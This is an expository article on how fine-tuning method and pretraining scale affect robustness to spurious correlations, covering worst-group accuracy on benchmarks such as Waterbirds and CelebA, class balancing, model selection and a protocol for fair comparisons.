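# Fine-tuning method, pretraining scale and robustness to spurious correlations

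## Spurious correlations, worst-group accuracy and the ways to adapt a pretrained model

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird pictures for testing whether an image classifier relies on the bird or the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to label each picture "waterbird" (such as a gull or mallard) or "landbird". In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. A classifier could therefore label 95% of the training pictures correctly using only the background.

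A pattern of this kind is a spurious correlation, and it can cause harm. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites a medical case in which models that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays relied on the presence of a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition. The models did poorly on untreated patients, who are the ones a doctor would want them to find.

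Most people now build a classifier by adapting a pretrained model, a neural network already trained on a large, general collection of images or text, to their own much smaller dataset. Pretrained models come in many sizes, and there are half a dozen common ways to adapt one. Does a bigger pretrained model do better on images where the background is misleading, and does that depend on the adaptation method?

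### Groups and worst-group accuracy

The background in Waterbirds is the spurious attribute: a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. The shape of the bill and the feet would be core features, since they carry what the label is about. A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give their sizes in the training data:

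| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are the minority groups. Both are rare within their class, and their backgrounds point to the wrong label.

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst:

WGA = min over groups g of acc(g)

Average accuracy, by contrast, weights each group by its share of the data, so it hides poor accuracy on small groups. A classifier that is right on every picture in the two large groups and on half the pictures in each of the two small ones gets 3,498 + 1,057 + 92 + 28 = 4,675 of the 4,795 pictures right, an average accuracy of 97.5%. Its worst-group accuracy is 50%, which is no better than chance on a task with two labels. A classifier that used only the background and ignored the bird would still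 score 95% on average, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

The first of these classifiers is close to what people get in practice. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

They trained it by empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary procedure, which looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples:

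minimize over θ: (1/n) Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

A group with n_g examples enters the average with weight n_g/n, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry about 1.2% of the weight in the objective. The ResNet-50 still reached 100% training accuracy on every group, including these 56, and the failure appeared only on new pictures. The network had fitted the rare examples in a way that did not generalize to others like them. Training accuracy therefore will not reveal the problem, even when broken down by group. Detecting it requires held-out examples whose groups are known.

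Average accuracies on Waterbirds are not always comparable across papers. The test set is deliberately more balanced than the training set, with half of the landbirds and half of the waterbirds in front of the "wrong" background. The classifier from the worked example would score 75% on it if every picture counted equally. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight the test groups by their shares in the training data, as do LaBonte and colleagues. *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations* (Mehta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) reports plain accuracy over all the pictures. The same model's average accuracy can differ by twenty points between the two conventions, but its worst-group accuracy is the same under both.

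### CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI

Much of the evidence on the subject comes from Waterbirds and three other benchmarks.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, labeled by whether the person's hair is blond. The spurious attribute is gender, and non-blond examples outnumber blond ones 5.71 to 1.

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or non-toxic, with about 7.8 non-toxic comments for every toxic one. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a gender, race or religion.

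Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the label is whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The three classes are equally frequent. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing").

| Benchmark | Training examples | Class ratio | Smallest group | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
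| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 3.31 : 1 | waterbirds on land | 56 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 5.71 : 1 | blond men | 1,387 |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 7.8 : 1 | toxic, no identity | 12,731 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1 : 1 : 1 | entailment with negation | 1,521 |

The four differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. In CelebA, the gender cue is strong in only one direction. About 98% of the men are not blond, so "man" predicts "not blond" very well, but 76% of the women are not blond either, so "woman" predicts very little. Blond men are the only group that is both small and at odds with the cue. The test set has only 180 of them, so one photograph changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group, a wider gap than on Waterbirds.

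The cue in CivilComments is much weaker. About 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of those that do not. Non-toxic comments that mention an identity are a minority group only in the sense that they are the smaller part of their class; there are 90,337 of them, a third of the training data. Two versions of this benchmark are in use. *WILDS* (2020), the collection of benchmarks that supplies the data split, keeps eight identities separate and scores sixteen groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each identity. The version in the table merges the identities into a single yes-or-no attribute and has four groups. Worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

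In MultiNLI, the correlation comes from how the data was made. Crowd workers received a sentence and wrote others that followed from it, contradicted it or were neutral. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that this procedure left clues in the new sentences, and that for a good part of the data one can tell the label from the second sentence alone. Negation is one such clue, and about three quarters of the pairs that contain it are contradictions. The smallest group is entailment with negation, but ordinary models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation, a somewhat larger group, according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). Finding the worst group therefore requires measuring accuracy on every group, because the smallest is not always the worst. Using BERT, a pretrained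 language model, Sagawa and colleagues got 82.5% average accuracy and 65.7% worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI.

### Which weights move

A classifier built on a pretrained model has two parts. The encoder is the stack of pretrained layers that turns an input into features, a list of numbers that describe it. The head is the final linear layer that turns those features into a prediction. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write this as

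f(x) = v · g_B(x)

where B stands for the weights of the encoder and v for those of the head. The encoder comes with pretrained weights B₀. The head usually has to start from random numbers, because the new task has labels of its own. The two parts are very unequal in size: a ResNet-50 encoder has about 23.5 million weights and produces 2,048 features, so a head for two labels needs only about 4,100.

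Full fine-tuning (FT) trains B and v together by gradient descent, with B starting at B₀. Linear probing (LP) keeps B at B₀ and trains only the head v. Since each picture's features never change under linear probing, one can compute them once, store them, and fit the head as an ordinary logistic regression, which takes little compute. Linear probing also tests the pretrained features themselves, because the head can use only what it can get from a weighted sum of them.

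LP-FT combines linear probing and full fine-tuning. It first fits the head on the frozen encoder, then trains all the weights. The second stage differs from ordinary full fine-tuning only in that the head starts out fitted instead of random. Kumar and colleagues point out that LP-FT takes about as much computation as full fine-tuning, because the first stage takes so little.

Parameter-efficient tuning methods, mainly adapters, low-rank adaptation and prompt tuning, train a small set of added or selected weights and freeze the rest. Researchers developed most of them to save memory and storage rather than to improve robustness. Full fine-tuning produces a complete copy of the model for every task.

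Adapters are small modules inserted into each layer of a transformer, the network design behind current language models and many image models. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019), each module reduces its d input numbers to m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the input. The modules initially add almost nothing, so the network starts out computing nearly what it did before. Training changes only the adapters, the layer-normalization parameters (which rescale the signals inside each layer) and the head. One adapter has 2md + d + m parameters, or 132,160 if d is 1,024 and m is 64.

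Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, adds no new layers. It takes an existing weight matrix W, freezes it, and trains a correction to it:

W + BA

(B here is a new matrix, not the encoder weights of the previous formula.) If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which is kept small. For a W of 1,024 by 1,024, full fine-tuning trains 1,048,576 weights. LoRA at rank 8 trains 1,024 × 8 for B and 8 × 1,024 for A, or 16,384 in total, one sixty-fourth as many. At this rank, the correction BA can change what W does along at most eight directions. Training starts with B at zero and A random, so BA is zero and the model starts out identical to the pretrained one. A constant factor, α/r, scales the correction. After training, one can add the scaled correction to W and discard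 A and B, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

The term "LoRA" does not fully specify a method. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices of a transformer, while other researchers also adapt its other large matrices, and the rank varies widely. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* that classification usually requires training a head as well. They also call the pair of thin matrices "adapters", which can be confused with the inserted modules of the same name.

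Prompt tuning leaves the model's layers unchanged and trains part of the input. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a vector before processing it. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) puts a few extra vectors in front of the text and trains only those. It uses no head, because the model writes its answer as text. Five such vectors contain 20,480 weights, compared with 11 billion in the full model. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to images. It places the trained vectors alongside the image patches, either at the first layer or at every layer, and also trains a linear head.

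| Method | Pretrained encoder weights | What trains | Can the features of a given input change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | all move | encoder and head | yes |
| Linear probing | frozen | head | no |
| LP-FT | frozen, then all move | head, then encoder and head | yes, in the second stage |
| Adapters | frozen, except layer normalization | inserted modules, layer normalization, head | yes |
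| LoRA | frozen | B and A, usually a head | yes |
| Prompt tuning | frozen | added input vectors, sometimes a head | yes |

Of the six methods, only linear probing guarantees that the pretrained features stay the same, as the last column shows. People often describe LoRA, adapters and prompt tuning as keeping the pretrained model frozen, which is nearly true of the weights. But adding a trained correction to a frozen weight matrix changes the features, and so does adding extra vectors to a frozen network's input. If a spurious correlation returns because the features change, these parameter-efficient methods don't guarantee protection against it; at most they limit how far the features can change.

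*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) compares full fine-tuning, LoRA and linear probing on Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 language models with one to four billion weights. It includes full fine-tuning only for the smaller model of each family. Gaps like this make it harder to tell how fine-tuning method and pretraining scale together affect robustness to spurious correlations, because a comparison of all the methods would be most useful for the larger models.

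### Model size and pretraining data

A "bigger" pretrained model can have more weights or can have been pretrained on more data. Published models often differ in both, and then we cannot tell from a better score which of the two helped.

Some experiments hold either model size or pretraining data fixed. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of one image network, ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 million to 87.7 million weights, all pretrained on ImageNet-1K, so any trend across the six is a trend in model size. Mehta and colleagues held the architecture fixed and compared a vision transformer, ViT-L/16, pretrained on ImageNet with one pretrained on SWAG, a larger collection in which hashtags serve as labels. With a linear probe on Waterbirds, the ImageNet version reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.7% and the SWAG version 78.9%. Model size cannot explain that difference, but the amount of data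 may. The labels could also have affected the features, since hashtags are a different kind of label from ImageNet's categories.

Published findings on model size differ. Pham and colleagues found that larger pretrained models did no worse on the worst group than smaller ones and often did better, and they recommend using larger models when group labels are missing. LaBonte and colleagues also found a benefit, but only with appropriate class balancing, which makes the labels equally frequent during training.

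### Improving the features or overwriting them

There are two opposed expectations about what full fine-tuning should do to the worst group, and both are reasonable.

The optimistic view is that fine-tuning improves the encoder's features for the task. The encoder wasn't pretrained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so its features may capture the relevant details only faintly or not at all. A linear probe can use only the existing features, whereas fine-tuning can sharpen them. There is good evidence that this improves ordinary accuracy. Jia and colleagues compared the two methods on five fine-grained recognition tasks, one of which uses the bird photographs that went into Waterbirds. With the same encoder, full fine-tuning averaged 88.5% accuracy and linear probing 79.3%.

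The pessimistic expectation is that fine-tuning will damage an encoder that is already good. If pretraining has produced features that separate the bird from its surroundings, fine-tuning on a small training set may overwrite them with narrower ones, because the background alone predicts the right label 95% of the time. Kumar and colleagues offer a theory of how fine-tuning distorts features in this way. In their tests on ten datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on test data like the training data (85% to 83%), but less accurate on test data from a different source (59% to 66%).

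Those ten datasets, however, are not spurious-correlation benchmarks. Several of them test on kinds of images that are absent from the training set, such as sketches for a model trained on photographs. The Waterbirds training set, by contrast, includes 56 images of waterbirds on land, and full fine-tuning can learn from them. The loss that Kumar and colleagues measured may therefore not carry over to minority groups, and this has to be tested. The question matters more as models grow because, if the loss does carry over, a better encoder has more to lose. The advantage of a large pretrained model could then show up under a linear probe and vanish under full fine-tuning.

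## How to compare adaptation methods across model sizes fairly

To claim that the advantage of a large pretrained model vanishes under full fine-tuning, one needs four measurements: the worst-group accuracy of a small and a large model, each under linear probing and under full fine-tuning. The interaction between method and size is the gain from size under full fine-tuning minus the same gain under linear probing:

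interaction = [WGA(FT, large) − WGA(FT, small)] − [WGA(LP, large) − WGA(LP, small)]

A value of zero means that a larger model helps both methods equally, even if one method is far better at every size. A negative value means that full fine-tuning benefits less from the larger model than linear probing does, as the pessimistic view predicts. Full fine-tuning may still have the higher worst-group accuracy at both sizes, so a negative value doesn't make linear probing the better choice.

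Measuring the interaction between adaptation method and model size requires results across sizes for each method. In *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, a master's thesis from Georgia Tech, Zhang (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 models on Waterbirds rises from 69.2% at the smallest size to 81.1% at the largest, a gain of 11.9 points. The interaction, fine-tuning's gain minus a linear probe's, would be positive if the probe gained 5 points on the same two models and negative if it gained 20.

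### Points, errors and noise

Gains in percentage points can mislead when one method starts close to 100%. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Invented example | Small model | Large model | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 60% | 70% | 10 | 25% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 92% | 7 | 47% |

Full fine-tuning seems to benefit less from size when gains are measured in percentage points, since its accuracy rises by 7 points and the probe's by 10, an interaction of −3. But the larger model removes almost half of the fine-tuned model's errors (from 15 per hundred to 8) and a quarter of the probe's (from 40 to 30), which suggests that fine-tuning benefits more. Both descriptions are correct. Someone who deploys the classifier may care most about mistakes avoided per hundred examples, and by that count the probe gained more. However, a three-point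 difference near the ceiling is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning spoils good features.

A claimed interaction is safer if it has the same sign on both measures, and safest if the ranking of methods flips between model sizes. If full fine-tuning beats linear probing on the small model but loses to it on the large one, rescaling the measure cannot remove that reversal.

Noise is a bigger problem for an interaction than for a single accuracy, because an interaction combines four noisy numbers. If each has an independent standard deviation of s, the interaction has a standard deviation of 2s. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports a standard deviation of 3.7 points in worst-group accuracy across five runs of fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on CelebA with the same settings. If all four measurements varied that much, the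 interaction would have a standard deviation of 7.4 points with a single run of each, and still 3.3 points after averaging five runs of each. These estimates are somewhat high because a linear probe should vary less between runs, but they leave out the sampling error from a small test group. With 180 blond men and an accuracy of 80%, that error is about three points for one model, although part of it cancels when all the models are tested on the same photographs.

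### Three ways to balance the classes

Class balancing needs no group labels, so it is available to almost anyone. LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways of doing it:

- Subsetting removes random examples from the larger classes, once, before training, until every class is as small as the smallest.
- Upsampling keeps all the data but changes how often each example comes up. For each draw it picks a label uniformly at random and then a random example with that label, so that the mini-batches (the handfuls of examples behind each training step) are balanced on average.
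- Upweighting multiplies the loss on every example of the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes, which is 5.71 on CelebA.

Upsampling and upweighting amount to the same objective on average. The names are not standard: Idrissi and colleagues call subsetting "subsampling" and upsampling "reweighting".

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-V2 Base on Waterbirds and CelebA and a BERT Base on CivilComments, with three random seeds each. They trained without early stopping until the loss was close to zero, which took about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under upsampling and upweighting collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing.

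LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting to the minority group within the minority class. This is plausible because, over 20 passes through CelebA, upsampling draws each photograph of a blond person about 67 times and each photograph of a non-blond person about 12 times. The photographs drawn 67 times include the 1,387 of blond men, which a large network can memorize. They did not test this explanation directly, but they note that well-timed early stopping seems to mitigate the collapse, which is consistent with overfitting.

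Subsetting avoids the repetition but can discard too many examples from a small minority group. On Waterbirds it cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, and since it removes them at random, only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water remain. Their share of the training data falls from 3.8% to 2.5%, and worst-group accuracy falls too. On CelebA, subsetting removes only non-blond people, who are split about evenly between men and women. It keeps every blond man, so their share rises from 0.9% to 2.9%, and worst-group accuracy improves. Whether subsetting helps therefore depends on whether the larger class contains a small minority group, which someone without group labels may not know.

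To get around both problems, LaBonte and colleagues propose a mixture method. It first removes examples from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 2:1, and then upsamples the smaller class the rest of the way. A ratio of 1:1 is plain subsetting, and the original ratio of the dataset is plain upsampling. On Waterbirds, a ratio of 2:1 keeps 2,226 landbirds, of which about 111 are on water, and draws each waterbird only twice as often as each landbird. The best method on each benchmark was:

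| Benchmark | Best method | Class ratio after removal | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | mixture | 2:1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | subsetting | 1:1 | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | mixture | 3:1 | 77.6% |

On CelebA, the mixture method did not beat subsetting, though it made the collapse much milder. When LaBonte and colleagues skipped the removal step and only adjusted the sampling so that mini-batches had the chosen ratio, the results were worse, because this left the classes partly unbalanced.

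Idrissi and colleagues ranked the methods differently. They advise against subsetting by class, which did worse than upsampling on all of their benchmarks: 82.4% against 86.1% on Waterbirds, 79.9% against 82.9% on CelebA, and 51.2% against 67.5% on CivilComments. But they used group labels to select the best epoch of each run, so a collapse late in training could not lower their scores. Their training curves also show that upsampling often peaks early and then declines. The two papers' rankings differ mostly because of when training stopped.

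### How balancing can create an interaction

The choice of balancing method can reverse the effect of model size. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), larger models had a higher worst-group error than smaller ones when the groups were balanced by reweighting, but a lower one when the groups were balanced by removing data. On CelebA, a large model had a worst-group error of 15.1% with data removal, compared with 25.6% for a small model with reweighting. LaBonte and colleagues also found that the effect of model size in full fine-tuning depended on the balancing method.

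Balancing also affects the two adaptation methods differently. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, saw the same collapse on CelebA and CivilComments when they used upsampling and upweighting to balance groups instead of classes, so group labels alone do not prevent it. Retraining only the last layer on fixed features did not cause the collapse. Upsampling for both methods, though it looks like equal treatment, may therefore make full fine-tuning collapse but not the linear probe. If the larger model collapses more, the comparison will show a negative interaction between full fine-tuning and model size that a different balancing method would have reduced or removed.

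Another risk is that the two methods are trained on data with different group proportions. Zhang, whose thesis draws on both Georgia Tech papers, concludes that class balancing helps robustness largely because it improves group balance as a side effect. Hill and colleagues varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups while holding the total amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer clearly outperformed ordinary training only when the retraining data were more balanced than the original training data.

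A comparison can easily favor a linear probe by accident if the probe is trained on more balanced data than the fine-tuned network. In the Waterbirds training set, only about 5% of each class is on the "wrong" background. The official validation set splits each class almost evenly, with 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. A linear probe fitted on the validation set would beat a network fine-tuned on the training set partly because of this balance, so both methods need to be trained on the same examples.

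### Training length, optimizer and learning rate

Sagawa and colleagues applied ordinary training to a pretrained ResNet-50 and got worst-group accuracies of 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues also used ordinary training and a pretrained ResNet-50, but got 85.5% and 79.7%. They tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch size, and kept the combination and epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The results differ by about 25 and 39 points on the same architecture and benchmarks, which is enough to hide most effects of model size.

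The learning rate mattered most in their experiments, but regularization also mattered. When they allowed only runs with a small weight decay and no early stopping, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell by an average of 9.4 points across the four benchmarks.

A head on frozen features and a whole network need different learning rates, so using identical settings everywhere does not make the comparison fair. In their ResNet experiments, LaBonte and colleagues trained the head alone by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 10⁻³ for 20 epochs. For the whole network they used AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight, starting at 10⁻⁵ and running for 100 epochs on Waterbirds. These are reasonable defaults, which they did not tune, but the difference between their two curves reflects the optimizer and the training length as well as which weights were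 trained.

A fair comparison gives every combination of method and model size the same tuning effort and lets the settings differ. If a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ suits the small model better than the large one, using it for both flattens the fine-tuning curve across model sizes for a reason unrelated to the models' features. Training every model for the same number of epochs has a similar effect, because large models often reach 100% training accuracy when small ones do not, and once a model has begun to memorize, long training reduces accuracy most on the worst group.

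### Choosing a model without group labels

Tuning produces a candidate model at each epoch of each run, and the rule for choosing among them can matter more than the balancing method. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and by 10.4 to 24.4 points across the seven methods they compared.

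Selecting models with group labels can also distort the interaction between adaptation method and model size. Full fine-tuning produces many candidate models that differ widely in worst-group performance. Logistic regression on fixed features has only one best solution for each regularization strength, so there is less to choose from. Selection with group labels therefore tends to help full fine-tuning more, and the results may not apply to users without such labels.

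A good substitute is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever label the model does worst. It requires only the ordinary labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared several selection rules with an oracle that picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set:

| Selection rule | Loss on CelebA | Loss on CivilComments | Average over six datasets |
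|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 points | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 points | 13.7 points | 15.0 points |

LaBonte and colleagues found the same in a narrower test, in which they chose only among balancing methods and mixture ratios. Selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same choice as selecting with group labels on all three benchmarks. Selecting by the bias-unsupervised validation score, which also needs no group labels, led to the same choice on CelebA and CivilComments. On Waterbirds it led to upsampling, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.9% instead of 81.1%.

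The Waterbirds result is a little too favorable, however. Half of each class in its validation set is on the "wrong" background, so worst-class accuracy gives the minority groups half the weight. In a validation set held out from the training data, their share would be about 5%. CelebA is a more realistic test because only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in its validation set are men, so accuracy on the blond class is mostly accuracy on women. That may be why Yang and colleagues found a larger loss on CelebA than on average.

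### Separating size from architecture and pretraining data

Yang and colleagues also varied the pretrained model. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently from ImageNet-1K to the larger ImageNet-21K to SWAG. Supervised pretraining beat self-supervised pretraining (which uses no labels) in most of their experiments. Neither ResNets nor vision transformers performed better overall.

When the larger of two models also had more pretraining data, the effect of the data does not cancel out in the interaction between method and model size, even though both methods start from the same two pretrained models. The interaction still correctly describes those two models, but it could arise because full fine-tuning overwrites what the extra pretraining data taught, and the number of weights might play no part.

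### Defects of the benchmarks

Some labels in Waterbirds are wrong. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds are labeled "waterbird" because of similar species names, and that some background photographs already had birds in them, so a picture labeled "landbird" can show both kinds. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that about 4% of the species labels are wrong in the photo collection that supplied the birds. Many of those errors would confuse one landbird with another, which would leave the Waterbirds label correct.

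The mislabeled landbirds affect worst-group accuracy disproportionately because some of them end up in the group of waterbirds on land, which is usually the hardest. A classifier that correctly recognizes one of these birds as a landbird is marked wrong. This lowers the worst-group accuracy that a good classifier can reach, which hides improvement in the models that come close to that limit.

It is hard to tell how much the errors matter. *MaskTune* reports a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for ordinary training on a corrected version, and contrasts this with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported on the original. But Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% on the uncorrected benchmark by tuning alone, so the corrections may account for only a small part of the roughly 20-point gap. LaBonte and colleagues and Hill and colleagues both use the original labels, which at least keeps their results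 comparable with older ones.

Researchers score CivilComments on either four groups or sixteen, depending on whether they merge the identities. Merging can hide differences in accuracy between identities. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the classifier was right on 60.1% of the non-toxic comments that mention Muslims but only 44.0% of those that mention Black people. The four-group version would combine both into a single group of non-toxic comments that mention any identity.

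The choice of sixteen groups is also somewhat arbitrary. *WILDS* combined some of the original identities and dropped one, psychiatric or mental illness, for lack of data. The groups also overlap, as *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points out, so a comment that mentions two identities counts in two groups. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) adds a group for every combination of two identities and a label, bringing the total to 72, and every method's worst-group accuracy falls. It could not have risen, because adding groups to the original sixteen can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. Yang and colleagues use another version, with 148,304 training comments instead of 269,038.

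MultiNLI may not be much of a test of spurious correlations. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared how well two models explain the worst test group, one trained with more weight on small groups and one trained ordinarily. The reweighted model did much better on CelebA and Waterbirds but slightly worse on MultiNLI. The paper also expected benchmarks with similar scores on this measure to rank methods similarly, which held for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments but not for MultiNLI. Even valid benchmarks can disagree, so an interaction between method and model size would be hard to interpret if it were averaged over all four.

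### A protocol for a sound comparison

1. Take at least three sizes of one architecture, all with the same pretraining data and objective.
2. Adapt every size by linear probing and by full fine-tuning, on the same training examples.
3. Run the comparison without class balancing and again with subsetting or the mixture method. If the sign of the interaction changes, report that as the finding.
4. Tune the learning rate, regularization and stopping time separately for each combination of method and size, with the same number of trials for each.
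5. Select models by worst-class accuracy on data with the same group proportions as the training set. Report the result of selection with group labels next to it, as an upper estimate.
6. Repeat each combination with at least five random seeds, and give the interaction with its standard error, both in points and as a difference in the share of errors removed.
7. Report the accuracy of every group, and state which Waterbirds labels and which CivilComments groups were used.
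8. Keep the benchmarks separate, and give MultiNLI the least weight.

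## Linear probing as models and pretraining data grow

A linear probe is the natural first method to try with a new pretrained model, because it takes little compute and its worst-group accuracy is a baseline for methods that need more. Running it on encoders of several sizes shows how much increasing model size helps when the encoder stays frozen.

### Eighteen encoders on Waterbirds

Mehta and colleagues ran this test on Waterbirds with 18 publicly available image networks, including convolutional networks (ResNets and RegNetYs) and vision transformers (ViTs). Some were pretrained on ImageNet, some with SWAG, and some with SWAG before all their weights were fine-tuned on ImageNet. None of the encoders was trained on Waterbirds. For each one, they trained a linear head by ordinary ERM for 20 epochs, tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and averaged the results over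 three random seeds.

In the table, the letter in a ViT's name stands for its size (Base, Large or Huge), and the number is the side length of its image patches in pixels. The number in a RegNetY's name is the computation it needs per image, in millions (MF) or billions (GF) of operations.

| Encoders, from small to large | Pretraining | WGA of an ordinary probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 34, 50, 101, 152 | ImageNet | 61.2, 64.8, 69.7, 68.0, 67.1 |
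| RegNetY 400MF, 800MF, 1.6GF, 3.2GF, 8GF, 16GF, 32GF | ImageNet | 62.2, 67.5, 65.6, 67.4, 66.9, 64.6, 67.2 |
| ViT-B/16, L/16 | ImageNet | 65.3, 66.7 |
| RegNetY 16GF, 32GF, 128GF | SWAG | 80.8, 83.0, 84.4 |
| ViT-B/16, L/16, H/14 | SWAG | 74.9, 78.9, 82.1 |
| RegNetY 16GF, 32GF, 128GF | SWAG, then ImageNet | 83.1, 85.7, 87.4 |
| ViT-B/16, L/16, H/14 | SWAG, then ImageNet | 77.8, 87.1, 90.1 |

With ImageNet pretraining, model size soon stops helping. The RegNetYs gain nothing between 800MF and 32GF, a fortyfold increase in computation. The ResNets peak at ResNet-50 and then drop by 2.6 points, but this is weak evidence of a real decline because a test group of 642 images has a sampling error of about 1.8 points at this accuracy.

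Changing the pretraining data has a much larger effect. The same 16GF RegNetY rises from 64.6% with ImageNet pretraining to 80.8% with SWAG. Going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 adds 1.4 points with ImageNet pretraining, 4.1 with SWAG, and 9.3 with SWAG followed by ImageNet. These results suggest that a larger model helps a linear probe little unless it is also pretrained on more data.

Patch size complicates the comparison a little. With ImageNet pretraining, ViT-B/32 scored 57.8% and ViT-L/32 scored 59.7%, about seven points below the versions with finer patches. Using finer patches therefore raised the score several times as much as moving from Base to Large. The Huge model has slightly finer patches than the other two in its row, which may explain some of its lead.

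The second round of ImageNet training changes every weight of the encoder, yet the probe improved by 2 to 8 points in all six cases. Full training therefore does not necessarily damage features for the worst group. ImageNet is large and varied and includes dozens of bird species, whereas the Waterbirds training set is small and has a strong shortcut.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that large vision transformers do better than large convolutional networks, but this holds only for the last stage of pretraining. ViT-H/14 beats the largest RegNetY by 2.7 points at that stage but trails it by 2.3 points with SWAG alone.

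They also compare their best probe, at 90.1%, with the 89.2% that a ResNet-50 reached under group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimize the worst group's loss. The comparison shows that a good frozen encoder can make up for missing group labels in training, but the two encoders are too different to show that probing is the better method. The researchers did use group labels to choose the probes' settings, keeping those with the best worst-group accuracy, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

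The paper mislabels all four groups in its list of group sizes, swapping both bird and background. For example, it lists the 3,498 landbirds on land as waterbirds on water. This doesn't affect the worst-group accuracies, because the minimum over the groups does not depend on their names.

### Why a frozen encoder still allows the shortcut

Freezing the encoder prevents training on Waterbirds from changing the features, but it does not remove the large amount of information about image backgrounds that they already contain.

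Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured how encoders combine an object with its surroundings. They compared the feature vector of an object pasted onto a background with the sum of the vectors for the object alone and the background alone. Over 300,000 such composites, the average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, which are both trained to match images with their captions. It was 0.72 for an ImageNet encoder and 0.66 for DINOv2, which is trained without labels. The larger version of each model scored about the same.

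A score near 1 means that the picture's features are close to the sum of the bird's features and the background's, so a linear head can pick up either part. A lower score means only that the encoder combines the two less additively, so the features may still contain information about the background.

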